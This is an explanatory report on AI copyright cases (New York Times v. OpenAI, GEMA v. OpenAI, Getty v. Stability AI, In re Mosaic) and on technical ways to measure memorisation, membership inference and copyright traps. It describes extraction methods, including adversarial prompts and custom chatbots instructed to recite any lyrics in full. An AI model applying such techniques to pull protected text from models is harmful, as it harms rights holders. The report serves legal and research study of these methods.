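If two million missing conversations had resembled the rest, they would have contained two or three matches. They would have needed about 24 matches to double OpenAI's count, which is ten times the rate in the sample. That could have happened if people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall were much more likely than others to delete their chats. Nobody can check, because OpenAI has told the court that it cannot restore what it deleted.

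The sample also excluded conversations whose logs no longer existed. News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI destroyed virtually all logs from its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. They say it also destroyed billions of consumer chats that users had deleted or had chosen not to save. In May 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI publicly opposed the order as an invasion of its users' privacy, and the publishers claim that it kept deleting logs. The rate of one in 833,000 therefore describes only the consumer conversations that survived, which may differ from the rest.

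#### Replies that draw on live web pages

Since early 2023 ChatGPT has been able to search the web with a feature that OpenAI calls Browse. It turns the user's question into a search query and gets links and short snippets from Microsoft's Bing search engine. It then selects pages that seem relevant, fetches them and writes an answer from excerpts. The publishers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding.

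If ChatGPT fetches web pages before answering and its answer repeats 30 words of an article, the words probably came from one of those pages, and the model may never have trained on the article. A text search alone cannot distinguish this from memorisation, so the analyst also needs to know whether ChatGPT fetched a page during the conversation. Both kinds of copying may matter to a court, but someone tracing training data would have to exclude text copied from fetched pages.

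The publishers allege that OpenAI's deletions and substitutions left too few browsing conversations in the sample. The 88 million additional logs cannot make up for this because they contain no browsing conversations. OpenAI answers that in over 96% of the instances where the publishers accuse Browse of copying, it received only a snippet from Bing and never requested the page.

#### What determined testers extracted

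Few people ask a chatbot for an old news article, so the logs are weak evidence of how much a model has memorised. Extraction tests are better evidence, and both sides ran them. OpenAI's expert prompted its models about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no regurgitation in more than 68,000 outputs. He then tried adversarial prompts, designed to force out training text, on 19 articles. After more than 9,400 attempts, he obtained 2.3% of their content on average.

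Experts for the Times, the Daily News papers and Ziff Davis used over 250 million prompts, including on models that OpenAI never released to the public. According to OpenAI, which treats the amounts as tiny, they extracted some text from fewer than 2.6% of their clients' articles, and on average less than 4.4% of each of those. For the Times, which asserts rights in 6,030,928 articles, 2.6% would be about 157,000 articles. A model can evidently contain parts of many articles that hardly any user ever sees in its output.

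Such tests are hard to judge without the prompts, since a prompt may already contain much of the article. In March 2026 OpenAI asked Wang to order the publishers to hand over the prompts and outputs behind the examples in the Times's complaint, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026).

### What awaits a ruling

On September 4, 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers all moved for summary judgment. The book authors also want a partial ruling, which they request in Class Plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026). OpenAI reports an even lower rate for their books, with at most 0.00007% of logs containing text from them, typically a few dozen words, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors’ US copyright claims* (2026).

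OpenAI argues that training on news articles is fair use and that rare regurgitation does not change this. The publishers reply that OpenAI had no need to copy the articles. They say the defendants' own experts admit that the models could have learned to generalise without news content, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). This is an argument about counterfactual influence. If a model would be just as good without the articles, OpenAI had less justification for copying them, but a licence to use them is also worth less, which is awkward for publishers that hope to sell one.

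The US government supports OpenAI on training. The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) argues that judges must assess training separately from outputs, and that a "tiny sliver" of outputs that reconstruct articles could not justify a remedy against training. It also rejects the market dilution theory from Kadrey. If Stein agrees, the dispute over the 24 matches will hardly affect liability for training, but it will still matter for claims about outputs.

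Stein has also accepted 56 amicus briefs, which are arguments from people and organisations outside the case. Hendrix lists the News/Media Alliance, ProPublica and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA among the publishers' supporters, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Library Association among OpenAI's. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supports neither side. According to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026), the foundation considers the training probably fair, but not ChatGPT's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in its answers.

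### Inspection under seal

The publishers' experts have searched OpenAI's training data and its users' conversations, and have tested unreleased models. The publishers' lawyers have questioned an OpenAI witness under oath about the company's internal studies. Outside researchers can't demand any of this, and safety evaluators get only the access a developer agrees to give.

Very little of what they learned is public. The motion for sanctions reveals that Project Giraffe existed, but the findings of its evaluations are redacted. The publishers accuse the defendants of copying at five stages, and the public version of their brief redacts every description of the fifth. Researchers who doubted the figure of 24 could not repeat the search, because they have no access to the logs. The inspection also concerns older models. *Opinion & Order* (Stein, 2025) put on hold claims about nine later models,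 including o3 and GPT-5.

OpenAI says that the plaintiffs' lawyers cited a key study without disclosing that they had funded it, and that the plaintiffs withdrew the study in October 2026 after the court granted OpenAI's motion to strike.

The case also gives developers a reason to run memorisation tests through their lawyers, because a company can often withhold documents that its lawyers commissioned for a lawsuit. The publishers asked Wang to make OpenAI produce the regurgitation evaluations it had run since they sued, or at least list the ones it was withholding as privileged. She refused but left them free to ask again.

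## GEMA v. OpenAI and Getty v. Stability AI: is a copy inside the model?

ChatGPT rarely reproduces a news article for a user, but its weights may hold parts of many articles. If the weights count as a copy, a developer could be liable for text that no user ever sees. Two European courts ruled on this question in November 2025 and seem to disagree. On November 4, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs. A week later, the Regional Court in Munich (Landgericht München I, or LG München I) held that two OpenAI models contained copies of German song lyrics.

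The two courts disagreed more because of differences in the evidence than differences in the law. The Munich judges could read the lyrics in ChatGPT's replies, while nobody in the London case claimed that the model stored a photograph.

### Munich: nine lyrics and a few simple questions

GEMA licenses music in Germany on behalf of songwriters and publishers. It sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, including "Atemlos" by Kristina Bach and "Männer" by Herbert Grönemeyer. According to LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), OpenAI did not dispute that GPT-4 and GPT-4o were trained on the lyrics. GEMA therefore only had to prove that the models still contained them.

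GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT for each song's lyrics by title, and then for the chorus and the first two verses. ChatGPT did not search the web during these tests, so the words had to come from the model. Some tests used custom versions of ChatGPT whose instructions described them as experts who could reproduce any lyrics correctly and in full. The replies differed from the originals in places, but the judges found the songs clearly recognisable.

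OpenAI argued that GEMA had provoked these replies by trying its prompts several times. To show how far a user can steer a model, OpenAI submitted a riddle with 13 questions. One asked for six times six and another for the surname of Germany's goalkeeper at the 2014 World Cup, and the answers, in order, formed lines from two of the songs. The judges thought the riddle helped GEMA, because GEMA's lawyers had obtained the lyrics with simpler prompts. They also found the lyrics too long and complex to have been reproduced by coincidence.

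The tests establish that the models could recite the lyrics, but not how often they would. OpenAI said GEMA's own exhibits showed inconsistent replies, and the court did not estimate a rate.

German courts treat any physical fixation of a work as a copy if people can perceive the work from it, directly or through a device. OpenAI said its models store only patterns learned from the training data as a whole, not particular texts. LG München I considered this distinction irrelevant. An MP3 file is still a copy even though it discards much of the original recording, and so are JPEG files, some of which scatter the information about a picture throughout the file. GEMA therefore did not have to find which weights held a song.

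The judges went further than the evidence required, saying that a copy can exist even if perceiving it takes special knowledge, such as full access to the model's parameters. On that view, memorised text is a copy whether or not an ordinary user can retrieve it.

OpenAI also relied on an exception in EU law for text and data mining, which lets companies copy works to analyse them for patterns unless the owner has opted out. The court accepted that the exception covers training in principle, and excluded only the copies that remain in the model, because these serve no further analysis. This is slightly more generous to developers than the summary in Meese (2025), *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, which describes the ruling as applying the exception to the preparation of training data but not to training itself. But the court added that if developers cannot prevent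 memorisation, the exception does not cover training on copyrighted works at all. That could affect far more than the nine songs in this case, since OpenAI told the court that it cannot prevent regurgitation completely.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in its models and their outputs, and to disclose how much it had earned from doing so. It also held OpenAI liable for damages. An appeal is pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

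LG München I has since ruled the same way on music. On July 31, 2026, it ordered the music generator Suno to pay damages in another case brought by GEMA (Rath, 2026, *Klage der Gema*). According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the case concerned six sample compositions, and the judges again compared the model to an MP3 or JPEG file. After discussing the American doctrine of fair use for 30 pages, they also found that Suno's training in the United States infringed copyright.

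### London: a claim that did not depend on storage

Before the judge ruled, Getty withdrew its main claim over training because it had no evidence that Stability AI had trained Stable Diffusion in the UK, as Tobitt (2025) reported. It also abandoned its copyright claims over the images the model produced.

That left secondary infringement, which covers people who deal in infringing copies. Popple and Acton (2026) explain that Getty accused Stability of importing or distributing an "article" (the model) that it knew or had reason to believe was an infringing copy. Under the statute, an imported article can be an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. According to Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty argued that Stable Diffusion's weights met this condition.

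Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an AI model may in principle be an article, as the law firm CMS notes. But she held that a model which does not store or contain a copy cannot be an infringing copy, and that Stable Diffusion's weights had never stored Getty's photographs.

The judge in the Getty case did not have to weigh competing tests of what the model had memorised. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, Getty never argued that Stable Diffusion stored copies of its works, and Clifford Chance reports that the court recorded no evidence that any specific photograph had been memorised. The Freelance overstates the conflict when it describes the Suno ruling as directly contradicting the London one. A claimant in England who could get a model to output a near-exact photograph would bring evidence like GEMA's, which Getty lacked.

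The judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025. She wrote that the appeal had a "real prospect of success" and raised a pure question of law, according to Chambers' *Copyright and AI remain in focus for 2026*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that the case was due before the Court of Appeal in 2026.

The main question in the appeal is whether an infringing copy must contain a copy of the work. If Getty wins, a model could be an infringing copy even if it had memorised nothing, as long as making it involved unlawful copying. Claimants would then need provenance records showing which photographs the developer had copied to train the model, and would have little use for extraction tests.

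### How to measure memorisation

A single extraction attempt can mislead, because the software chooses tokens partly by chance. Researchers can learn more by calculating the probability that the model will continue a prompt with the exact words of the training text.

The probability of the whole continuation, p, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

p = P(first token | prompt) × P(second token | prompt and first token) × … × P(last token | everything before it)

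Suppose the continuation has 50 tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9. Then p = 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, so the model will recite the passage about once in 194 attempts.

A tester can try more than once. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 90% chance of at least one success therefore takes ln(0.1) / ln(1 − p) attempts, or about 446.

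Small changes in the model's confidence make an enormous difference:

| Probability of each correct token | Probability of all 50 tokens | Attempts for a 90% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 60.5% | 3 |
| 0.95 | 7.7% | 29 |
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 446 |
| 0.80 | 0.0014% | about 161,000 |

If 446 users each enter the same prompt once, the chance that at least one of them receives the passage is also 90%. A low probability per attempt is therefore less reassuring for a popular product, if its users actually enter such prompts.

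Testers can find p by feeding the model the prompt and the correct continuation together and reading off the probability it assigns to each token, instead of running the model hundreds of times. This is easy with an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights.

The result also depends on the sampling method, which is how the software chooses among possible tokens. The model gives the same continuation every time if the software always takes the most likely token, but the wording varies if it allows less likely ones. The two sides in Munich disagreed about whether this step belongs to the model. GEMA said that OpenAI had chosen to add the randomness and that the model contained the complete, unchanged lyrics. OpenAI denied that its technology had a separate sampling step, and said that always choosing the most likely token could make a model repeat itself endlessly. The lyrics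 were recognisable either way, so the judges could find a copy without resolving this dispute.

### What researchers extracted from 200 books

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) applied this method to whole books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, the pirated collection that Anthropic had also downloaded. They picked 100 at random and chose the rest deliberately, including popular titles and works by the plaintiffs in Kadrey v. Meta.

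For each book, the researchers took a passage of 100 tokens, used the first 50 as the prompt and calculated the probability that the model would generate the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters, which gave about 27,000 passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, or one success in a thousand attempts on average.

To check whether this threshold produced false positives, they ran the same test on text the models could not have memorised. Some of it came from four books published in 2025, after Meta finished collecting data for its Llama 3.1 models. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, every passage had a probability far below 0.1%. In *Great Big Beautiful Life*, one of the four books, the highest was around 0.00000000000001%. Reaching the threshold is therefore very good evidence that a model has memorised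 a passage.

Extracting a passage from a model is weaker evidence of where the model learned it. The researchers also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model that was not trained on whole copyrighted books, on *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates. They extracted four short passages, all famous quotations that Coates had included, among them lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. Phi 4 had probably learned them from other sources.

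The amount that models had memorised varied greatly. This table shows what share of each of two books falls within passages that a model would reproduce with at least the stated probability. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
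| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

All three models had trained on both books, so a book's presence in the training data is a poor guide to whether a model memorised it. Averages are also a poor guide, because a defendant can truthfully report a tiny average even when its model has memorised a whole novel. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, but essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*.

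Prompt length also affects how much text can be extracted. The researchers could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. Some of the text that a short-prompt test fails to extract is therefore memorised, but the model needs more context to reproduce it. The results for other books hardly changed, so longer prompts do not make everything extractable.

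These results don't show that someone could read *Beloved* by asking a model for it, because a tester who supplies 50 tokens to obtain the next 50 already needs about half of the book. With *Harry Potter*, however, the researchers got Llama 3.1 70B to generate nearly the whole book from only the first few words of chapter one, using about 100 lines of standard code. The output scored 0.992 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match.

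These results complicate the 50-token ceiling that Meta's expert reported in Kadrey. The models had memorised little of most of the plaintiffs' books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised much of Coates's. The two findings are compatible because Meta's expert tested post-trained models, while Cooper and colleagues tested models that only continue a passage, and asked them for just 50 tokens at a time.

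Cooper and colleagues also conclude that class actions are poorly suited to claims about memorisation, because a court would need separate evidence for each book and model. The plaintiffs in Bartz avoided this problem by relying on the downloading of books instead.

### When is a copy easy enough to extract?

These probabilities do not establish how likely a model must be to reproduce a work before it counts as containing a copy. US law defines a copy as an object in which someone has fixed a work and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, if necessary with a machine. The definition does not specify whether the machine must work every time, as a DVD player does, or whether it is enough for a model to output a page once in, say, 194 attempts.

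Lemley and Cooper expect US courts applying current law to take a functional approach and find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is "straightforward" to extract. They call this result unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented Meta, Anthropic and Stability AI in some of the cases they discuss, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

The prediction fits Kadrey, where Chhabria dismissed the argument about snippets because Llama could reproduce so little. Cooper and colleagues similarly think that a developer is more responsible for copying when a simple prompt produces a match than when a plaintiff's lawyer runs thousands of prompts to get one.

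Under this test, the lyrics in GEMA would probably count as copies, because GEMA's lawyers only had to ask for a song by its title. *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B probably would too, although extracting it takes a little code. *Sandman Slim* would not. *Beloved* is a much harder case, because it depends on whether the court thinks a user would supply 800 tokens of the novel as a prompt.

Even a numerical threshold would leave room for argument, because how easily a passage can be extracted depends on the method. A passage with a probability of about 0.1% takes about a thousand attempts to extract by sampling. In later work, Cooper and colleagues found that such a passage often comes out nearly word for word on the first attempt if the tester instead uses a method that searches for the likeliest sequence.

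The functional approach also differs from the Munich ruling. LG München I relied on simple prompts as evidence that the lyrics were in the model, but it did not define a copy as text that simple prompts can extract. The two approaches reach the same result for GEMA's songs, but may reach opposite results for text that the weights store but the product never outputs.

### What output filters change

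A developer can pass the functional test without removing anything from the model. An output filter might compare each reply with an index of protected works and block any that match too closely. Extraction is then no longer straightforward for users, so a court might find no copy in the model even though its weights have not changed.

OpenAI told LG München I that it repeatedly adjusts a model's weights in post-training to avoid unwanted outputs, and that many of its measures are partly meant to stop the model from generating text that matches its training data. It called regurgitation a "rare bug" that it continually works to fix. But it also said that nobody can undo training, and that current research offers no way to make a model unlearn particular content. By this account, post-training differs from a filter because it changes the weights, but its purpose is still to control the model's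 output.

There is a good argument that copyright law should require developers only to keep infringing text out of a model's outputs. Authors lose sales to memorised text only if readers can get it from a chatbot. Cooper and colleagues accept that a model which memorises works but generates only non-infringing outputs has a strong claim to fair use. Judge Alsup gave weight to Anthropic's filters in Bartz, and Judge Chhabria gave weight to Meta's post-training in Kadrey. European law may also push developers to block infringing outputs. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested Google could be liable for infringing replies from its Gemini chatbot.

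This argument is persuasive for a product that runs on the developer's own servers. It does not work for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without a filter. If Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of *Harry Potter*, every download may distribute another one. Cooper and colleagues conservatively estimate a million downloads. They see no good policy reason to treat open-weight models more harshly than closed ones, but current law may do so.

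An output filter would not have been enough in Munich either, because the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in its models as well as in their outputs. If the ruling survives on appeal, developers who operate in Germany will have a reason to prevent memorisation during training or find a way to remove memorised text afterwards. The functional test gives them much less reason to do either.

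A safety audit may need to check what a model's weights contain, even when the filter works perfectly. Suppose a model has memorised instructions for making a toxin, and the developer's filter blocks every reply that contains them. Testing the product would not reveal the instructions, but someone who stole the weights could run the model without the filter.

The functional test may discourage developers from allowing that kind of check. Token probabilities make memorisation easy to measure, and a company that withholds them makes it harder for plaintiffs and safety researchers to extract memorised text. Open-weight developers cannot withhold them, so they give researchers much better evidence but carry more of the legal risk.

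### Fair learning: judging the training instead

A court could instead examine how the developer trained the model. In *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose asking whether any training decision substantially affected how much the model memorised. They borrow partly from product liability, where a court may ask whether a design defect caused an injury. A filter would not affect the answer because developers add it after training.

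The proposal would fit within fair use, where judges already consider design. Wei and colleagues point to an earlier case over Google's image search. Google's use of small, low-resolution thumbnails counted in its favour because they helped people find pictures but were poor substitutes for the originals. Choosing to train on fewer duplicates might also count in a developer's favour.

They also object to judging a model by its outputs alone. A language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so the right prompt can make it produce almost anything. In OpenAI's riddle in Munich, for example, the questions effectively contained most of the lyrics. The objection is weaker against a carefully designed extraction test. The controls in the book study separate memorised text from unseen text by many orders of magnitude.

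As a demonstration, Wei and colleagues asked whether repeating training data had made Pythia, a family of open models, memorise more. Pythia trained on a public collection of 22 datasets, and the collection's creators had repeated the datasets they considered best. Some, such as Wikipedia, appeared up to three times.

Training another model without the repetition and comparing the two would measure the decision's counterfactual influence, but this usually takes too much compute. Wei and colleagues instead relied on documents that the creators had set aside at random before training. Since only chance separated these from the documents used to train Pythia, they could estimate the effect of repetition from the difference between the two groups.

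They measured memorisation in four ways:

- how well the model predicted a text overall
- how well it predicted the least likely tokens, a measure from research on membership inference
- how many of the next 10 tokens it got right after seeing 40
- whether it got all 10 right

Because the creators had picked the datasets deliberately rather than at random, the researchers could only look for correlations between datasets and memorisation. These are weaker evidence of causation than random assignment would have provided.

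The book study suggests where a court might apply such a test. Llama 3 models had memorised more of particular books than Llama 2 models of similar size. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 49% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 4% for a DeepSeek model and 6% for a Qwen model of roughly the same size. Wei and colleagues note that Meta emphasised high-quality data late in Llama 3's training. That may or may not explain the difference, and a judge could order Meta to produce the records needed to find out. Cooper and colleagues similarly suggest that lawmakers may be less willing to protect developers that deliberately duplicated books.

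Fair learning would be harder to apply than it appears. Repeating good data can improve a model but also increase memorisation, so a judge would have to decide how much extra memorisation to accept for better performance. The measurements also count facts and stock phrases, although copyright protects only creative expression. Wei and colleagues say their figures should inform a judge's decision, not replace it.

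The proposal would still give developers a reason to test training decisions before committing to them, and to set aside random samples of their data for later comparison. A safety auditor could use the same samples to investigate whether repeating a dataset had strengthened a dangerous ability, which would be hard to do with a filter log.

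## In re Mosaic: when a statistical test counts as evidence of training

The publishers suing OpenAI could search its training data because a court ordered discovery. A plaintiff who cannot yet show that a developer used a particular book may never get discovery. Morgante (2025), in *Discovery Block In Authors’ Direct Infringement Claim Against Mosaic AI Program*, asks how copyright holders can prove what a model trained on when developers keep the details secret. They might use a statistical test that looks for traces of the book in the finished model.

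### A claim dismissed for lack of facts

In 2024 five authors sued the software company Databricks and its subsidiary MosaicML. According to the *Order Granting Leave to Amend* (2025) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, they first alleged that MosaicML had trained its MPT language models on a dataset containing some of their books. They later added a claim that Databricks had infringed their copyright with its newer DBRX models. By May 2025 the two sides had taken a discovery dispute about DBRX to a magistrate judge, as their joint *Discovery Statement re DBRX in In re Mosaic* (2025) records.

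On August 19, 2025, Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the DBRX claim. The plaintiffs had alleged, "on information and belief", that Databricks used open datasets containing pirated copies of their books. Breyer wanted facts about what Databricks had actually used, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Breyer grants Mosaic ML’s partial motion to dismiss copyright claims* (2025). The claims over MPT continued, according to Bloomberg Law's *Databricks Beats Authors’ Copyright Claims Over One AI Model* (2025).

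Three weeks later, another judge in the same district dismissed claims over ten Google models because the plaintiffs had not connected their works to those models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Wins Partial Victory in AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). But Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026) reports that most of the claims authors brought against NVIDIA survived, based on allegations that the company had trained several models on books from shadow libraries.

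The authors who sued in Mosaic eventually got their facts from discovery, and Breyer (2026), in *Order Denying Motions to Dismiss and Strike*, let a new version of their DBRX claim go ahead. The public order redacts the details but shows that they now allege copying during DBRX's early development, not in its final training dataset. Databricks argued that this was too remote from the finished model, and Breyer left the question for a later stage.

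Even an accurate test of the finished model would probably have missed this copying. If Databricks used the books only in early experiments, the final weights may contain no trace of them. The plaintiffs therefore needed Databricks's internal records.

Plaintiffs may also want to use a test to check what a developer has disclosed. Meta told a group of copyright plaintiffs that it had trained on nine magazine issues from a 17-year period. The judge said this "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. If a reliable test found signs of training on a tenth issue, the plaintiffs would have a specific reason to ask for more records.

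### How membership inference works

Membership inference rests on the fact that training makes a model better at predicting the texts it trained on. The analyst first gives each text a score. The simplest score is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the text. For a text of T tokens:

loss = −(1/T) × [ln P(first token) + ln P(second token | first) + … + ln P(last token | everything before it)]

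Lower loss means better prediction. The loss is 1.39 if the model gives every correct token a probability of 0.25, and 1.61 if it gives each a probability of 0.20.

A low loss does not prove that the model trained on the text, because some texts are easy to predict even if the model has never seen them. A model that has seen thousands of standard copyright notices can easily predict a new one, and a formulaic thriller is easier to predict than an experimental poem. The analyst therefore needs to compare the loss with the losses on similar texts that the model certainly never trained on.

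The analyst then chooses a threshold, and the test classifies any book that scores below it as used in training. If 50 out of 1,000 books that the model was not trained on score below the threshold, the false positive rate is 5%. The true positive rate is the share of books used in training that score below the same threshold. To measure it, the analyst needs books that the developer definitely used, and a plaintiff outside the company rarely has a list of those. The analyst may have to estimate the rate on a different model with public training data, and that estimate may not hold for the developer's model.

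Even good rates can mislead. Suppose a developer used 100 out of 1,000 candidate books, and a test has a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 60 of the 100 used books and 45 of the 900 unused ones. Only 60 of the 105 flagged books, or 57%, were really in the training data. In general, if s is the share of candidate books that the developer used:

chance that a flagged book was used = (s × true positive rate) / (s × true positive rate + (1 − s) × false positive rate)

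A stricter threshold misses more used books but makes each positive result more convincing. The second test in this table finds only one used book in twenty:

| Share of candidate books used | 60% true positives, 5% false positives | 5% true positives, 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92% | 98% |
| 10% | 57% | 85% |
| 1% | 11% | 34% |

In a US civil case, the plaintiff has to show that a fact is more likely true than not, sometimes expressed as a probability above 50%. On that reading, a positive result from the first test would be just enough if the developer used 10% of the candidates and far too little if it used 1%. An outsider doesn't know this share, so the plaintiff's expert has to assume one, and the other side's expert will assume a lower one.

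Provenance records can make a statistical test unnecessary. MosaicML has admitted downloading Books3 and the books portion of RedPajama, another training dataset, according to PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026). An author can therefore prove that MosaicML downloaded their book by showing that it is in Books3. Membership inference would be most useful where a company has made no such admission, but that is also where the starting share is hardest to defend.

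Training on a single book may also have very little effect on a model. Llama 3.1 70B memorised almost none of *Sandman Slim*, for example. Tests based on loss can detect fainter traces than extraction can, but an obscure novel that appears once among trillions of tokens may leave hardly any. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a developer didn't use a book.

### When the comparison texts are too different

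The main technical objection to these tests is that the comparison books often differ from the suspected ones in date or style. An analyst who wants books that a model could not have been trained on will naturally choose ones published after its developer stopped collecting data. But new books mention new people, events and slang, so the model would probably predict them less well than older books even if it had been trained on neither.

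In the example above, suppose 5% of the new comparison books fall below the threshold, but 20% of the older, unused candidates do, because they are easier to predict. The test still finds 60 of the 100 used books but now flags 180 of the 900 unused ones. The chance that a flagged book was used falls from 57% to 25%, while the expert still reports a false positive rate of 5%.

One check is to try separating the two groups without using the model. If a simple program can tell suspected books from comparison books by their vocabulary, a difference in loss may also reflect vocabulary. The test then cannot distinguish training from a difference in date, though this doesn't prove that the developer never used the books.

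The best comparison set is a random sample that the developer set aside before training, as the creators of Pythia's training data did. A plaintiff could request such a sample in discovery, if one exists, but could then also request the training data and search it directly.

Another option is to compare the suspected model with a reference model, ideally one trained on the same data without the disputed book. If the suspected model predicts the book much better than the reference model does, but the two do about equally well on other books, the difficulty of the text cannot explain the gap. This comparison comes close to measuring counterfactual influence, and it costs just as much. Using an existing model as the reference costs less, but its developer may have trained it on the book too, or on less fiction in general.

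This problem affects extraction much less. When Cooper and colleagues tested books from 2025, ordinary passages fell so far below their threshold for extraction that a few years' difference in vocabulary could not explain the gap. A passage that a model reproduces, like the lyrics in GEMA, is therefore stronger evidence of training than a low loss.

### Testing a whole collection

Dataset inference combines scores from many texts to test whether a developer trained on a collection. A newspaper with thousands of articles can use a signal that would be useless for a single article.

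Suppose training lowers an article's loss by a tenth of a standard deviation, which is a tenth of the typical spread in loss between articles. With a 5% false positive rate, a test of a single article would have a true positive rate of about 6%, barely better than guessing. Now compare the average loss of n suspected articles with that of n unseen ones. The expected difference, measured in standard errors, is:

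z = 0.1 × √(n/2)

With 2,000 articles in each group, z is about 3.2. If the articles are independent and the two groups are otherwise alike, a difference that large would arise by chance in fewer than one in a thousand comparisons.

The second condition is the weak point. If the newspaper's house style makes its articles a tenth of a standard deviation easier to predict than the comparison articles, the test gives the same result even if the developer never trained on the newspaper's articles. More data makes this worse, because 20,000 articles would raise z to 10 and make the false conclusion look certain. A novelist also can't meet the need for many texts by cutting one book into 2,000 passages, since passages by the same author about the same characters are not independent.

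A positive result for a collection doesn't identify which articles the developer used, and a US plaintiff must prove copying of each of its registered works. A publisher might use the result to get discovery and then search the training data for each article. The result could be more useful to a safety auditor, who needs to know whether a model that scores well on an exam meant to measure a dangerous skill trained on the exam questions. Evidence about the whole set of questions may be enough to discard the score.

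### Planting a text in advance

An author can solve the comparison problem by preparing before publication. A computer generates, say, 1,000 nonsense sentences by the same random process. The author picks one at random, inserts it in the work and keeps the other 999 secret. Researchers call the inserted sentence a copyright trap.

Once a model is available, the analyst calculates its loss on all 1,000 sentences. If the developer never used the work, each sentence is equally likely to have the lowest loss, so the planted one has a one in a thousand chance of ranking first. The planted sentence doesn't differ systematically from the others in date or style because the author picked it at random.

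The probability is exact for one trap chosen in advance, but not for the best result from a large group. If 1,000 authors each set a trap and none of their books were used, on average one of them will still see the planted sentence come first by chance. An expert should therefore report every trap tested.

Traps have practical limits too. They cannot help with books that were already in Books3 before anyone thought of planting them. A trap may have to appear many times in the training data to leave a measurable trace, but a developer's cleaning software can easily recognise and delete repeated nonsense. A novelist would have to print the trap where readers can see it, since a book cannot hide text the way a website can. The analyst also needs token probabilities, which a developer may withhold.

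### Asking the model to recognise a work

A recognition test can work without token probabilities. The tester shows the model an original passage from a book together with three paraphrases and asks which is the original. A model that guesses at random will be right 25% of the time. If a model gets 40 out of 100 questions right, the chance of doing so well by guessing is less than one in a thousand. Testers can adapt the test to models that process images by showing them stills from a film and asking for its title.

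However, random guessing is usually the wrong baseline. If another model wrote the paraphrases, the original may stand out because its prose is more distinctive, and a model that was not trained on the book could still pick the original 40% of the time. The tester has to run the same test on books the model certainly did not train on, which again requires a fair comparison set.

Recognition also doesn't show where the model learned the material. It may have learned a famous line from reviews, or may identify a film by an actor's face it learned from a publicity photograph. Obscure passages and unremarkable stills make better questions because they are less likely to appear outside the work, but the model is also less likely to recognise them even if it did train on the work.

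### An expert who asked a language model

The disputed expert in Mosaic used one language model to judge whether another had memorised the authors' works, rather than calculating probabilities. Researchers use this method, called LLM-as-judge, for tasks where simply comparing words works badly, such as rating an essay.

The defendants moved to exclude the authors' expert, arguing that prompting ChatGPT and "parroting" its outputs does not make someone an expert, given the limitations of language models (Mealey's *Mosaic Copyright Defendants*, 2026). The authors answered in August 2026 that he is an expert in training and using language models and easily passes a low bar for admissibility. They said his reliance on a language model was no reason to exclude his opinion that an AI model memorises their styles and works (Mealey's *Authors*, 2026).

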